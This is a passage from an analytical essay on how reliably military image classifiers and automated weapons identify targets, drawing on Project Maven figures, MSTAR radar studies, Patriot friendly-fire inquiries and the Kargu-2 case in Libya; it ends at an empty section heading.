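De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting a detector's worst result as well as its average, and testing it again whenever the familiar images or the underlying model change. For an army, that would mean new tests for each region, season and software update, using the weapon's own camera. The testers would also need images of the civilian objects found in each region.

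## Trials with military targets and images

Armed forces seldom publish tests that use a weapon's own camera and the civilian objects found in a given region. The public evidence on military classifiers is mostly officials' remarks, figures obtained by journalists and one often-repeated anecdote. More evidence is available for radar, because researchers can download large sets of radar images of vehicles and repeat each other's experiments.

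### A missile classifier with a new sensor

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first used data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was then right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. He blamed the training data.

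If both figures describe the same answers, the average confidence score was too high by 0.65. In the laboratory tests by Ovadia and colleagues, raw confidence scores were rarely off by even half that much. With an average score of 0.90, a weapon set to act on scores of 0.80 or higher would have acted on at least half of the answers, although only a quarter of all the answers were right.

This is weak evidence about how often such failures happen. Simpson was speaking to an audience, and the article doesn't give the number of images. If the program got 5 of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent. If it got 250 of 1,000 right, the range would be 22 to 28 per cent. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also all changed at once, so nobody can tell from his account which change caused the failure. Air Force Times was still citing the same two figures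 in 2026.

### Maven away from the desert

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and later extended it to satellite images. Staff view the detection software's results on a separate platform, the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says they can check the labels there. Maven is therefore not an autonomous weapon, but *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that Maven algorithms are now also used in weapons, including a loitering munition that could find and attack targets on its own.

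In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's work on imagery in 2023, says that Maven is highly accurate. But according to figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, as reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts.

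Manson's book gives newer figures for models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson said detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets. Scores began to recover after the Maven team gathered new satellite images of Russian tanks and had its suppliers retrain the software, but this took time. A large effort since 2023 to recognise Chinese ships has produced a successful demonstration, though Manson says accuracy is still below what anyone would want. On a boat with only one camera, a drop of spray can disrupt tracking.

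These percentages are hard to compare because "accuracy" can mean different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts accuracy at about 80 per cent in the first week of combat trials in 2017. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true. If software finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 100 rocks as vehicles, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 56 per cent of its detections are wrong.

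For civilians, the second kind of error matters more. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. Suppose it searches 100 square kilometres that contain 20 tanks, and finds 60 per cent of them. That gives 12 correct detections and 1,000 incorrect ones, so about one in 84 detections is a tank. An analyst can dismiss the rest, but a weapon that attacked every detection would attack those too. Not all the incorrect detections would be labelled as tanks, and a higher threshold would remove many of them, but the score of 60 per cent does not take them into account.

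The comparison with analysts also needs care. Manson said that the Maven team long struggled to judge its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Neither account of the Bloomberg figures gives the analysts' score in bad weather, so some of the software's fall in accuracy may reflect images that nobody could have read. Software may also notice civilians sooner than analysts do. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd who had walked into view just before a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the software detected him in less than a second.

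### Eight Marines and a person detector

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the best-known story about fooling a military classifier, from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robotic system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

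The software had learned what a walking person looks like, so these were familiar objects in unfamiliar forms. But the sample is tiny. Even if the eight attempts were independent, a detector that catches up to 31 per cent of such approaches could have produced this result, and Marines who shared a box were not independent. The article also doesn't report how often the detector spotted people who walked up to it normally that day. Scharre warned that the test was no guide to what AI could do in 2023. However, the vision-language models that Lin and colleagues tested in 2026 also missed many objects in unusual forms, so the weakness has not disappeared.

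The Marines were trying to hide, but a civilian who crawls out of rubble or carries a mattress may be just as hard to detect. Requiring a weapon to break off its attack when it detects people nearby would not protect civilians the weapon fails to detect.

Software can also make the opposite mistake. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a video demonstration from October 2020 in which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that an algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

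### Radar images of ten vehicles

A synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into an image, so it works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the pulses did not reach. The ground around it forms a speckled pattern that engineers call clutter.

For more than 25 years, researchers have mostly tested radar recognition on MSTAR, a public dataset from the 1990s. It contains radar images of ten kinds of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network learns from images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and has to name the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Networks now name about 99 per cent of them correctly.

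In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) reproduced this result with a modern network, which scored 99.1 per cent. Shaya then trained the network on the same images with a large square in the middle blacked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. With no vehicle visible, the network still scored 73.3 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

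It could do this because all the images of one kind of vehicle often had the same background, as *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) points out. The sites were all flat grassland, but grass height and moisture affect the radar echoes. Since the test images came from similar sites, a network that had learned to recognize the grass around a particular tank still identified the tank correctly. Radar researchers had warned about this in 2004 and 2005.

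Shaya's result shows that the background reveals the correct answer, but not how much a network relies on the background when the vehicle is also visible. Belloni and colleagues, whose experiment Shaya cites, tested a network that scored 98 per cent on whole images. Its accuracy fell to 33 per cent when they removed the background, and to 27 per cent when they removed the vehicle. Part of each fall may be due to the blank areas, which were also unfamiliar to the network.

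*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured the background's influence with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit between players, which here are the vehicle, its shadow and the background. The researchers replaced these parts with faint noise in every combination and averaged how much each added to the score for the correct answer.

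In a made-up example with two players, the vehicle and the background, the score is 0 with neither, 6 with the vehicle alone, 4 with the background alone and 8 with both. The vehicle adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 5. The background adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 3. The background therefore gets credit for 3 of the 8 points, or 37.5 per cent.

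In the eight networks the researchers tested, the background's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. The network with the largest share also had the best test score, 98.2 per cent, so an army that chose by test score would have picked the network that relied most on the grass in the background.

One cause was the contrast in brightness between the vehicle and the ground, which varied by type of vehicle but, for each type, was similar in the training and test images. When Li, Yang and colleagues evened out this contrast across types, the background's share fell, but large networks still relied on the texture of the ground.

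### New scenes and new angles

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) argues that results under MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that the problem is solved, and introduces a much larger dataset covering 40 kinds of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses and lorries, in five scenes and at four angles. Shaya repeated the experiments with covered images using this dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

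| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

The test with the same scenes divides the images at random. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, so the 90.8 per cent probably overstates the network's performance.

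In the last row, the network learned from images on sandstone and bare soil, then had to recognise vehicles among factories, city streets and woodland. On held-out images from the scenes it had trained on, it still got 96.8 per cent right. In the new scenes, it did better when it could not see the background, which had become misleading. But it still got more than two thirds of its answers wrong, so the background was only part of the problem. (The "vehicle only" images also included a little of the surrounding ground.)

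Training on more radar data did not solve this. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images. On MSTAR images without the vehicle, it scored 79.2 per cent, higher than the ordinary network. In the new scenes, it got only 16.8 per cent right. Shaya suggests that the training taught the model to represent terrain well, but did not test this, and tested only one such model, trained in one way.

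Shaya then varied the angle and kept the number of training images fixed at 230 for each kind of vehicle. A network trained on images from a single angle was right 83 to 89 per cent of the time at that angle. Across all the combinations tested, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not improve accuracy, and sometimes reduced it because fewer images were left at the most useful angle. A change of angle alone can therefore cause a fall in accuracy as steep as the one Simpson described, although his program had a different task.

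The most worrying result for civilians concerns gaps in the data. When the network had no images of any vehicle within 45 degrees of the test angle, it recognised vehicles of a few chosen kinds 22.4 per cent of the time. When Shaya added images of most other kinds from the test angle, accuracy on the chosen kinds fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network mostly mistook them for the vehicles it had seen from that angle.

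Suppose an army has photographed enemy tanks from every angle but buses only from the roadside. Its classifier may be more likely to mistake a bus seen from above for a tank than if it also lacked overhead images of tanks. This extrapolates from Shaya's vehicles, which were all civilian, but it gives armies a reason to collect images of civilian objects as thoroughly as images of targets.

A test is open-set if it includes kinds of object that are entirely missing from the training data, as a combine harvester would have been in Shaya's study. Shaya's test was easier than that, because the network had seen the neglected vehicles from other angles.

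### Why wartime data are scarce and soon out of date

Training one Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. A self-driving car company can send out vehicles to film more pedestrians, but an army cannot do the same with an enemy's missile launchers.

Armed forces have also failed to keep data they collected. When the Maven team wanted to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission. Manson told The Wire China that the team had access to several years of old drone video but could not integrate it with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services labelled images inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on them. The NGA now has a labelling contract worth 700 million dollars.

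The surviving data reflect where forces fought and what they wanted to look at. An army may have a lot of overhead video but very little from other viewpoints. Arthur Holland Michel, who studies military AI, asks in an article for Just Security how many children holding sticks appear in a dataset, if any. He also points out that a system that treats anyone with a gun as a threat will be biased against farmers who carry guns to protect livestock. He thinks no system can be free of such biases, and that armies should therefore limit each system to situations where its biases are less likely to matter.

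War then changes how the things in the images look. Holland Michel argues in *Known Unknowns* (2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample used to build and test a system. In Ukraine, tanks lost their turrets and disappeared under snow. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because of camouflage. Colijn and Podar add that correct labels can also become wrong when legal definitions change.

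An army can retrain its software, as the Maven team did, but only after new conditions appear. Manson considers this critical in the opening days of a war, when the data are most out of date.

#### Synthetic images

Developers increasingly fill gaps in their training data with synthetic data, artificial images made from real ones or from computer models of objects. With a good computer model of a missile launcher, they can produce correctly labelled images of it from many angles and in any weather. They can also vary the background so that it doesn't help a network identify the launcher.

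Synthetic images vary only in the ways their makers thought to vary them. When Li, Yang and colleagues altered the brightness of the ground in MSTAR images, the networks relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still used its texture, which the change had left intact. Synthetic images may also differ from real ones in ways a network can detect. The same researchers used outlines of vehicles and shadows calculated from computer models, and noted that some did not match the real radar images.

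Synthetic data are therefore most useful for filling gaps that engineers foresee. An engineer who realises that the drone will fly over farmland can buy a computer model of a harvester, but nobody will generate images of an improvised vehicle that does not yet exist. Testers also need some images of real harvesters to check whether the system's error rate on them matches its error rate on artificial ones.

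### What an error-free test shows

Testers often want to turn a record without errors into a limit on the true error rate. Suppose a classifier mistakes a share p of harvesters for tanks. If n trials are independent, the chance of no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which this would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to

p = 3/n

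because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the 300 harvesters classified without a mistake in the earlier example, 3/n gives the same limit of about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To get the limit down to 0.1 per cent, testers need 3,000. A single mistake in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean ten attacks on average if the drone came across 10,000 civilian vehicles. Holland Michel argues that an assurance of 99.9 per cent accuracy is not enough if an army can't explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases.

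Many tests also have fewer independent trials than they seem to. Suppose testers take 3,000 images of ten harvesters, 300 of each. If the classifier's mistakes depend mainly on the make and colour of the machine, the test is closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000. With ten trials and no mistakes, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the error rate is 26 per cent. MSTAR's standard test has 3,203 images, but they show only ten kinds of vehicle on similar grassland.

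The limit covers only the conditions that the testers sampled. Let s be the share of objects that the weapon will meet in conditions they did not sample. They know nothing about the error rate there, so in the worst case it is 100 per cent, and the limit on the overall rate becomes

(1 − s) × 3/n + s

With 3,000 error-free trials and s at 5 per cent, this is 5.1 per cent. Ten times as many trials in the same conditions would lower it only to 5.01 per cent. The testers would lower it far more by trying some of the missing conditions.

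But the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Six kinds of terrain, four seasons, five viewing angles and 20 kinds of civilian object make 2,400 combinations, and 300 trials of each would take 720,000 images. Testers could skip many of these if they knew that, say, the angle made no difference, but Shaya's results show that they would have to check.

#### After retraining

Retraining produces a different classifier, so the old trials and the limit based on them no longer apply. A version that has learned to recognise tanks in snow may have become worse at something else, such as telling snow-covered lorries from tanks.

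Testers can recover part of it without labelling new images, by running both versions on the same new images and measuring the share of answers that differ. The new version's error rate cannot exceed the old one's by more than this share, because wherever the versions agree, both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on all 3,000 of a set of independent images, the new error rate is at most about 0.1 percentage points higher in those conditions. This method works well for minor updates but is much less useful after the sort of retraining that Maven needed in Ukraine, which was meant to change the answers.

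Reusing the old test images is risky if developers have already seen the results. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that repeated tuning can fit a system to the setting where its developers test it and make it worse elsewhere. Their example is a weapon trained on images from many climates but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. Such a weapon may do badly in the tropics.

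Choosing between many algorithms has a similar effect. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in 2021 and 2022 the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine. If 1,500 algorithms all had a true error rate of 1 per cent, about 74 would make no mistakes in 300 trials by luck. Anyone who chose the best performers from such a test would have to test them again on new images.

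### What official accreditation covers

In 2024 the NGA launched a pilot to accredit computer-vision models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agency aimed to set a government standard for assessing the models' robustness and reliability. According to Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*, the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, called accreditation an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures".

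By this definition, the agency judges how developers build and test a model. It could catch a test set full of near-duplicates, or one that developers had already used for tuning. It does not certify that the model will recognise a bus in a particular town, and could hardly do so, since it cannot foresee everywhere people will use the model or every sensor they will use with it. The NGA says that its own models can run on other machine learning platforms as well as on Maven.

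By May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Companies that succeed may have an advantage in winning contracts, because their models count as vetted for operational use. A commander could easily assume that a vetted model has been tested for the place where he wants to use it. New images collected over 90 days would cover only about one season, so testers who want images of both snow and harvesters would have to use older ones.

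Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that no binding standards govern how countries design, validate or deploy military AI. Existing certification procedures, which were developed for conventional weapons, give little guidance on what to measure.

Soldiers can prepare only for the errors that testing finds. If tests show that a targeting camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers know to watch for this. Popular Science contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people. If testing never revealed that error, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

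## The record of weapons in combat

Combat exposes errors that testing missed. The best-documented cases involve air defence systems that follow written rules, partly because armed forces hold official inquiries when these systems shoot down friendly aircraft. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the United States and other states have for decades fielded systems that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions, such as the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and Harpy-class loitering munitions. Drones with trained classifiers are newer, and most of the public evidence about them comes from wreckage, manufacturers and journalists.

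### A Tornado that matched the profile of a missile

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the system's radar detects an object, its software classifies the object, and an interceptor flies to a calculated meeting point, using its own radar on the final approach. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon in that mode.

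During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries had the job of stopping ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, killing both crew members.

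1. The Tornado began its descent from about 18,000 feet. Its transponder should have answered radio queries with a code that marked it as friendly, but it had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
2. The Patriot's computer compared the aircraft's flight profile with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These criteria covered the many different missiles of this type available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them.
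3. The crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. The battery sent an encrypted query and got no reply. It did not have the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that worked with all coalition aircraft.
5. The crew had about one minute to decide. The object met every criterion and the rules of engagement allowed self-defence, so they fired.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

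US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British investigating board agreed about the transponder but also blamed the broad criteria, the rules of engagement, and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because any aircraft with a failed transponder could have met the same criteria.

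Transponder failure was a real possibility. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign. If the system had failed on one sortie in 1,000, about 41 friendly flights would have given no reply, compared with the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot crews engaged in the whole war.

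### The Navy jet ten days later

After the Tornado incident, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. The software could identify a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status, which was meant to let people check the target again first. On 2 April, Patriot missiles nevertheless shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

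There are two accounts of how this happened. According to Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was the missile's target. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile.

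According to Hawley, the system was tracking a false missile created by electromagnetic interference, not the jet. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker to search for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) likewise describes "ghost tracks", which could appear when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft.

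If Hawley is right, the error began before classification. The false track may have looked exactly like a ballistic missile, in which case a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have had nothing to flag. The agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a false missile, both would do so once in 10,000 cases. If interference between their radars caused both reports, both would report a false missile about as often as the interference occurred. An ensemble of classifiers has the same weakness when all its members learned from the same images.

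Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

### What the armed forces changed

In response to the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of action. There were no more missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

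The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. It thought the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists improvements including satellite radios for battalion command posts and better software for identifying and classifying objects. The Army also changed its training so that crews learned to question the system's classifications.

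Despite these changes, Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested later versions of the software, especially if a test departed from its script. Other systems have also hit friendly jets. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 in December 2024, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats a non-fatal shootdown in 2026 as a warning about AI. But a retired service member who had served in Kuwait told the magazine he was puzzled about how it could have happened, and his puzzlement is not evidence that software caused it.

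### Written rules and trained classifiers

Hawley calls the Patriot's software "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Part of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated much lower, where objects were more varied and harder to tell apart. Safeguard's logic was therefore used in conditions it was not designed for, much like a classifier trained in the desert and used in a jungle.

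The Tornado fell within the rule for missiles just as a combine harvester can fall within a classifier's region for tanks, since people drew both boundaries with other objects in mind. Because investigators can read a written rule, the British board could identify which features of the flight had met the criteria and recommend tighter ones based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Engineers could then check whether a descending Tornado still met them. With a trained classifier, engineers could add Tornados to the training data and test it again, but they would have no list of criteria to inspect, and retraining might change how it classifies other aircraft.

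The accident happened even though people could read the rule. The programmers may not have foreseen a Tornado, but Ding, citing Paul Scharre, writes that operational tests had already shown that Patriots might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that nobody corrected the problem or included it in operators' training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

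Ding mostly blames how the Pentagon bought software. Developers fixed the requirements early and consulted the soldiers who would use the system only near the end, when major changes were too expensive. This would be a problem for trained classifiers too. If soldiers first see a drone's list of categories after the developers have collected all the images, the developers may learn only then that the drone will fly over farms.

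### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most widely reported claim of an autonomous attack on people comes from two paragraphs by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. The panel described an offensive, announced on 27 March 2020, by forces of the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

According to the panel, combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions, then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and weapon.

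The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapons carried out which attacks. The panel's remark about connectivity describes what the weapons could do without a link, but the panel did not write that the link was absent in any particular attack. It identified no individual victim of an autonomous weapon and no mistaken target in these paragraphs. KPBS (2021) noted that an operator can use the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target, in either manual or autonomous mode.

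Later accounts filled some of these gaps. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge in which James Vincent correctly noted that the panel had not said outright that autonomous weapons killed anyone. But Vincent also wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drones. In the panel's text, that phrase follows a sentence about Pantsir air defence systems and most naturally refers to them. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons continually harassed the retreating units, but it gave no number of dead or wounded.

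The date is also less certain than it became in the press. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) placed the likely use of the Kargu-2 in March 2020. The panel wrote only that the attacks followed the start of the offensive, late that month, and its list of embargo violations gives 27 May as the date on which it identified the transfer of the Kargu-2. The same list has an entry for a Harpy, dated 6 April. The Harpy needs no trained classifier to find radars, so even if an autonomous attack took place in Libya, it did not have to involve AI. (The list covers transfers of weapons, not attacks.)

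The manufacturer, STM, had advertised that the Kargu-2 used machine learning against targets such as vehicles and people. After the panel's report, STM denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The company had an interest in making both statements. In The Verge's article, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that machine learning was used, while Jack McDonald of King's College London considered this unproven. McDonald also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

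Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether a person or its software chooses the target, so witnesses could not tell which had chosen it. Records of the radio link or the software's settings might show this, but the panel's two paragraphs cite none. The Libyan case is evidence that a weapon with autonomous functions reached a battlefield, but not of how often such a weapon makes mistakes.

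### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced more evidence about drones that only steer themselves to a target the operator has chosen. These are not autonomous weapons, but they can still hit the wrong vehicle. If smoke briefly hides a tank and a car comes out of the smoke, the software may start following the car.

The evidence that the Russian V2U chose its own targets is stronger than the evidence for the Kargu-2 in Libya. Outsiders cannot tell whether an operator was controlling the Kargu-2. According to specialists cited by CSIS, the V2U had none of the communication parts needed for remote control, so its operator could not have chosen a target after launch. But the operator could have programmed in a building's coordinates beforehand, so the missing parts do not prove that a classifier selected each target.

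Reports about what these drones recognise mention broad categories such as "military truck" and "person". A drone can correctly classify a farmer as a "person" and still kill a civilian, and a count of classification errors would not include that death. Distinguishing soldiers from civilians requires information that the reported categories do not include.

The July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia is the clearest public case of suspected harm from such a drone. Even if the software chose the exact target, perhaps a petrol station's propane tanks, at least three explanations remain:

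- The classifier mistook the tanks for something military.
- It correctly recognised them as fuel tanks, and someone had put fuel tanks in the target profile.
- It selected a different object, and the drone missed.

More varied training images might help with the first of these but not the second, where the fault would lie with whoever chose the profile or sent the drone into a city. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the drone's stored images and software, which are usually destroyed when it explodes on its target.

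Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian manufacturer, estimates that automatic targeting catches less than half of its targets. The estimate concerns missed military targets, so it is not evidence about attacks on civilian ones.

### Software that recommends targets

Israel has used software in Gaza to suggest people and buildings as targets, and reports in 2026 described AI-assisted targeting in Iran. Although these systems are not autonomous weapons, they can identify the wrong person or building, and the people who review their suggestions may not notice.

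If a program lists 1,000 people as fighters and is wrong about one in ten, attackers who follow the list would wrongly target at most 100 people, and fewer if reviewers catch some of the errors. But each attack may also kill relatives and neighbours, whether or not the target is a fighter. Investigators therefore cannot infer the program's error rate from the death toll. They would need the original list, a reliable record of who was a fighter, and the reviewers' decisions.

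Errors of this kind also differ from errors in a drone's image recognition. A program may wrongly put a man on the list because of his contacts or his telephone. The drone may then recognise his car perfectly, but this cannot correct the mistake in the list.

### When people identify the wrong target

On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Ding recounts from the official investigation that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

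This may not have been simply a human error that software would have avoided. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued angrily with his boss that it should have such an indicator.

Another possibility, from a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate information about the American aircraft, which really was descending. Ding also mentions a simpler explanation, that the crew mistook the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude.

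The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, while the crew of the Vincennes acted against correct data. Telling operators to trust the system more, or less, would have made one of these accidents more likely. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the two systems as a case study of how organisations affect people's reliance on automation. Researchers have also measured this reliance in experiments.

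In Kabul on 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white car for hours because they believed its driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. A drone strike on the car killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. The people watching correctly recognised a car but misjudged what its driver was doing, so a classifier that recognised cars without error would have given them no reason to call off the strike.

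The research organisation CNA has studied several thousand incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Drawing on that work, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that precision weapons do not help when soldiers mistake civilians for a military target and attack them. In such cases, a more accurate missile is more likely to kill the civilians.

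The incidents also include kinds of misidentification that would not show up in tests on single images. Soldiers may lose sight of a hostile vehicle and then follow a civilian one by mistake. They may fixate on a target and fail to see people who have just walked into the area, or they may overlook a red cross on a building. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that would warn operators in each of these situations. It could detect, for example, that a vehicle was no longer the one they had been tracking, or that more cars had parked near a building since someone estimated the likely civilian harm.

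They applied these ideas to a civilian-harm incident in Afghanistan and concluded that such software might have helped to avert it. This is plausible, but they made that judgement after the event, when everyone knew what the warning should have been. In a real operation, the same software would also produce false alarms. Even so, software that only warns people has an advantage over software that fires, because a false alarm about an unfamiliar object causes a delay rather than a death.

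CNA has also cautioned against assuming that new technology will reduce harm. CNA (2017) found that American systems had persistent difficulty working together, which increased the risk to civilians and friendly forces, and that autonomous systems might make this worse. The Patriot crew that could not see the wider air picture is an example of this problem.

### Whether machines need only do better than soldiers

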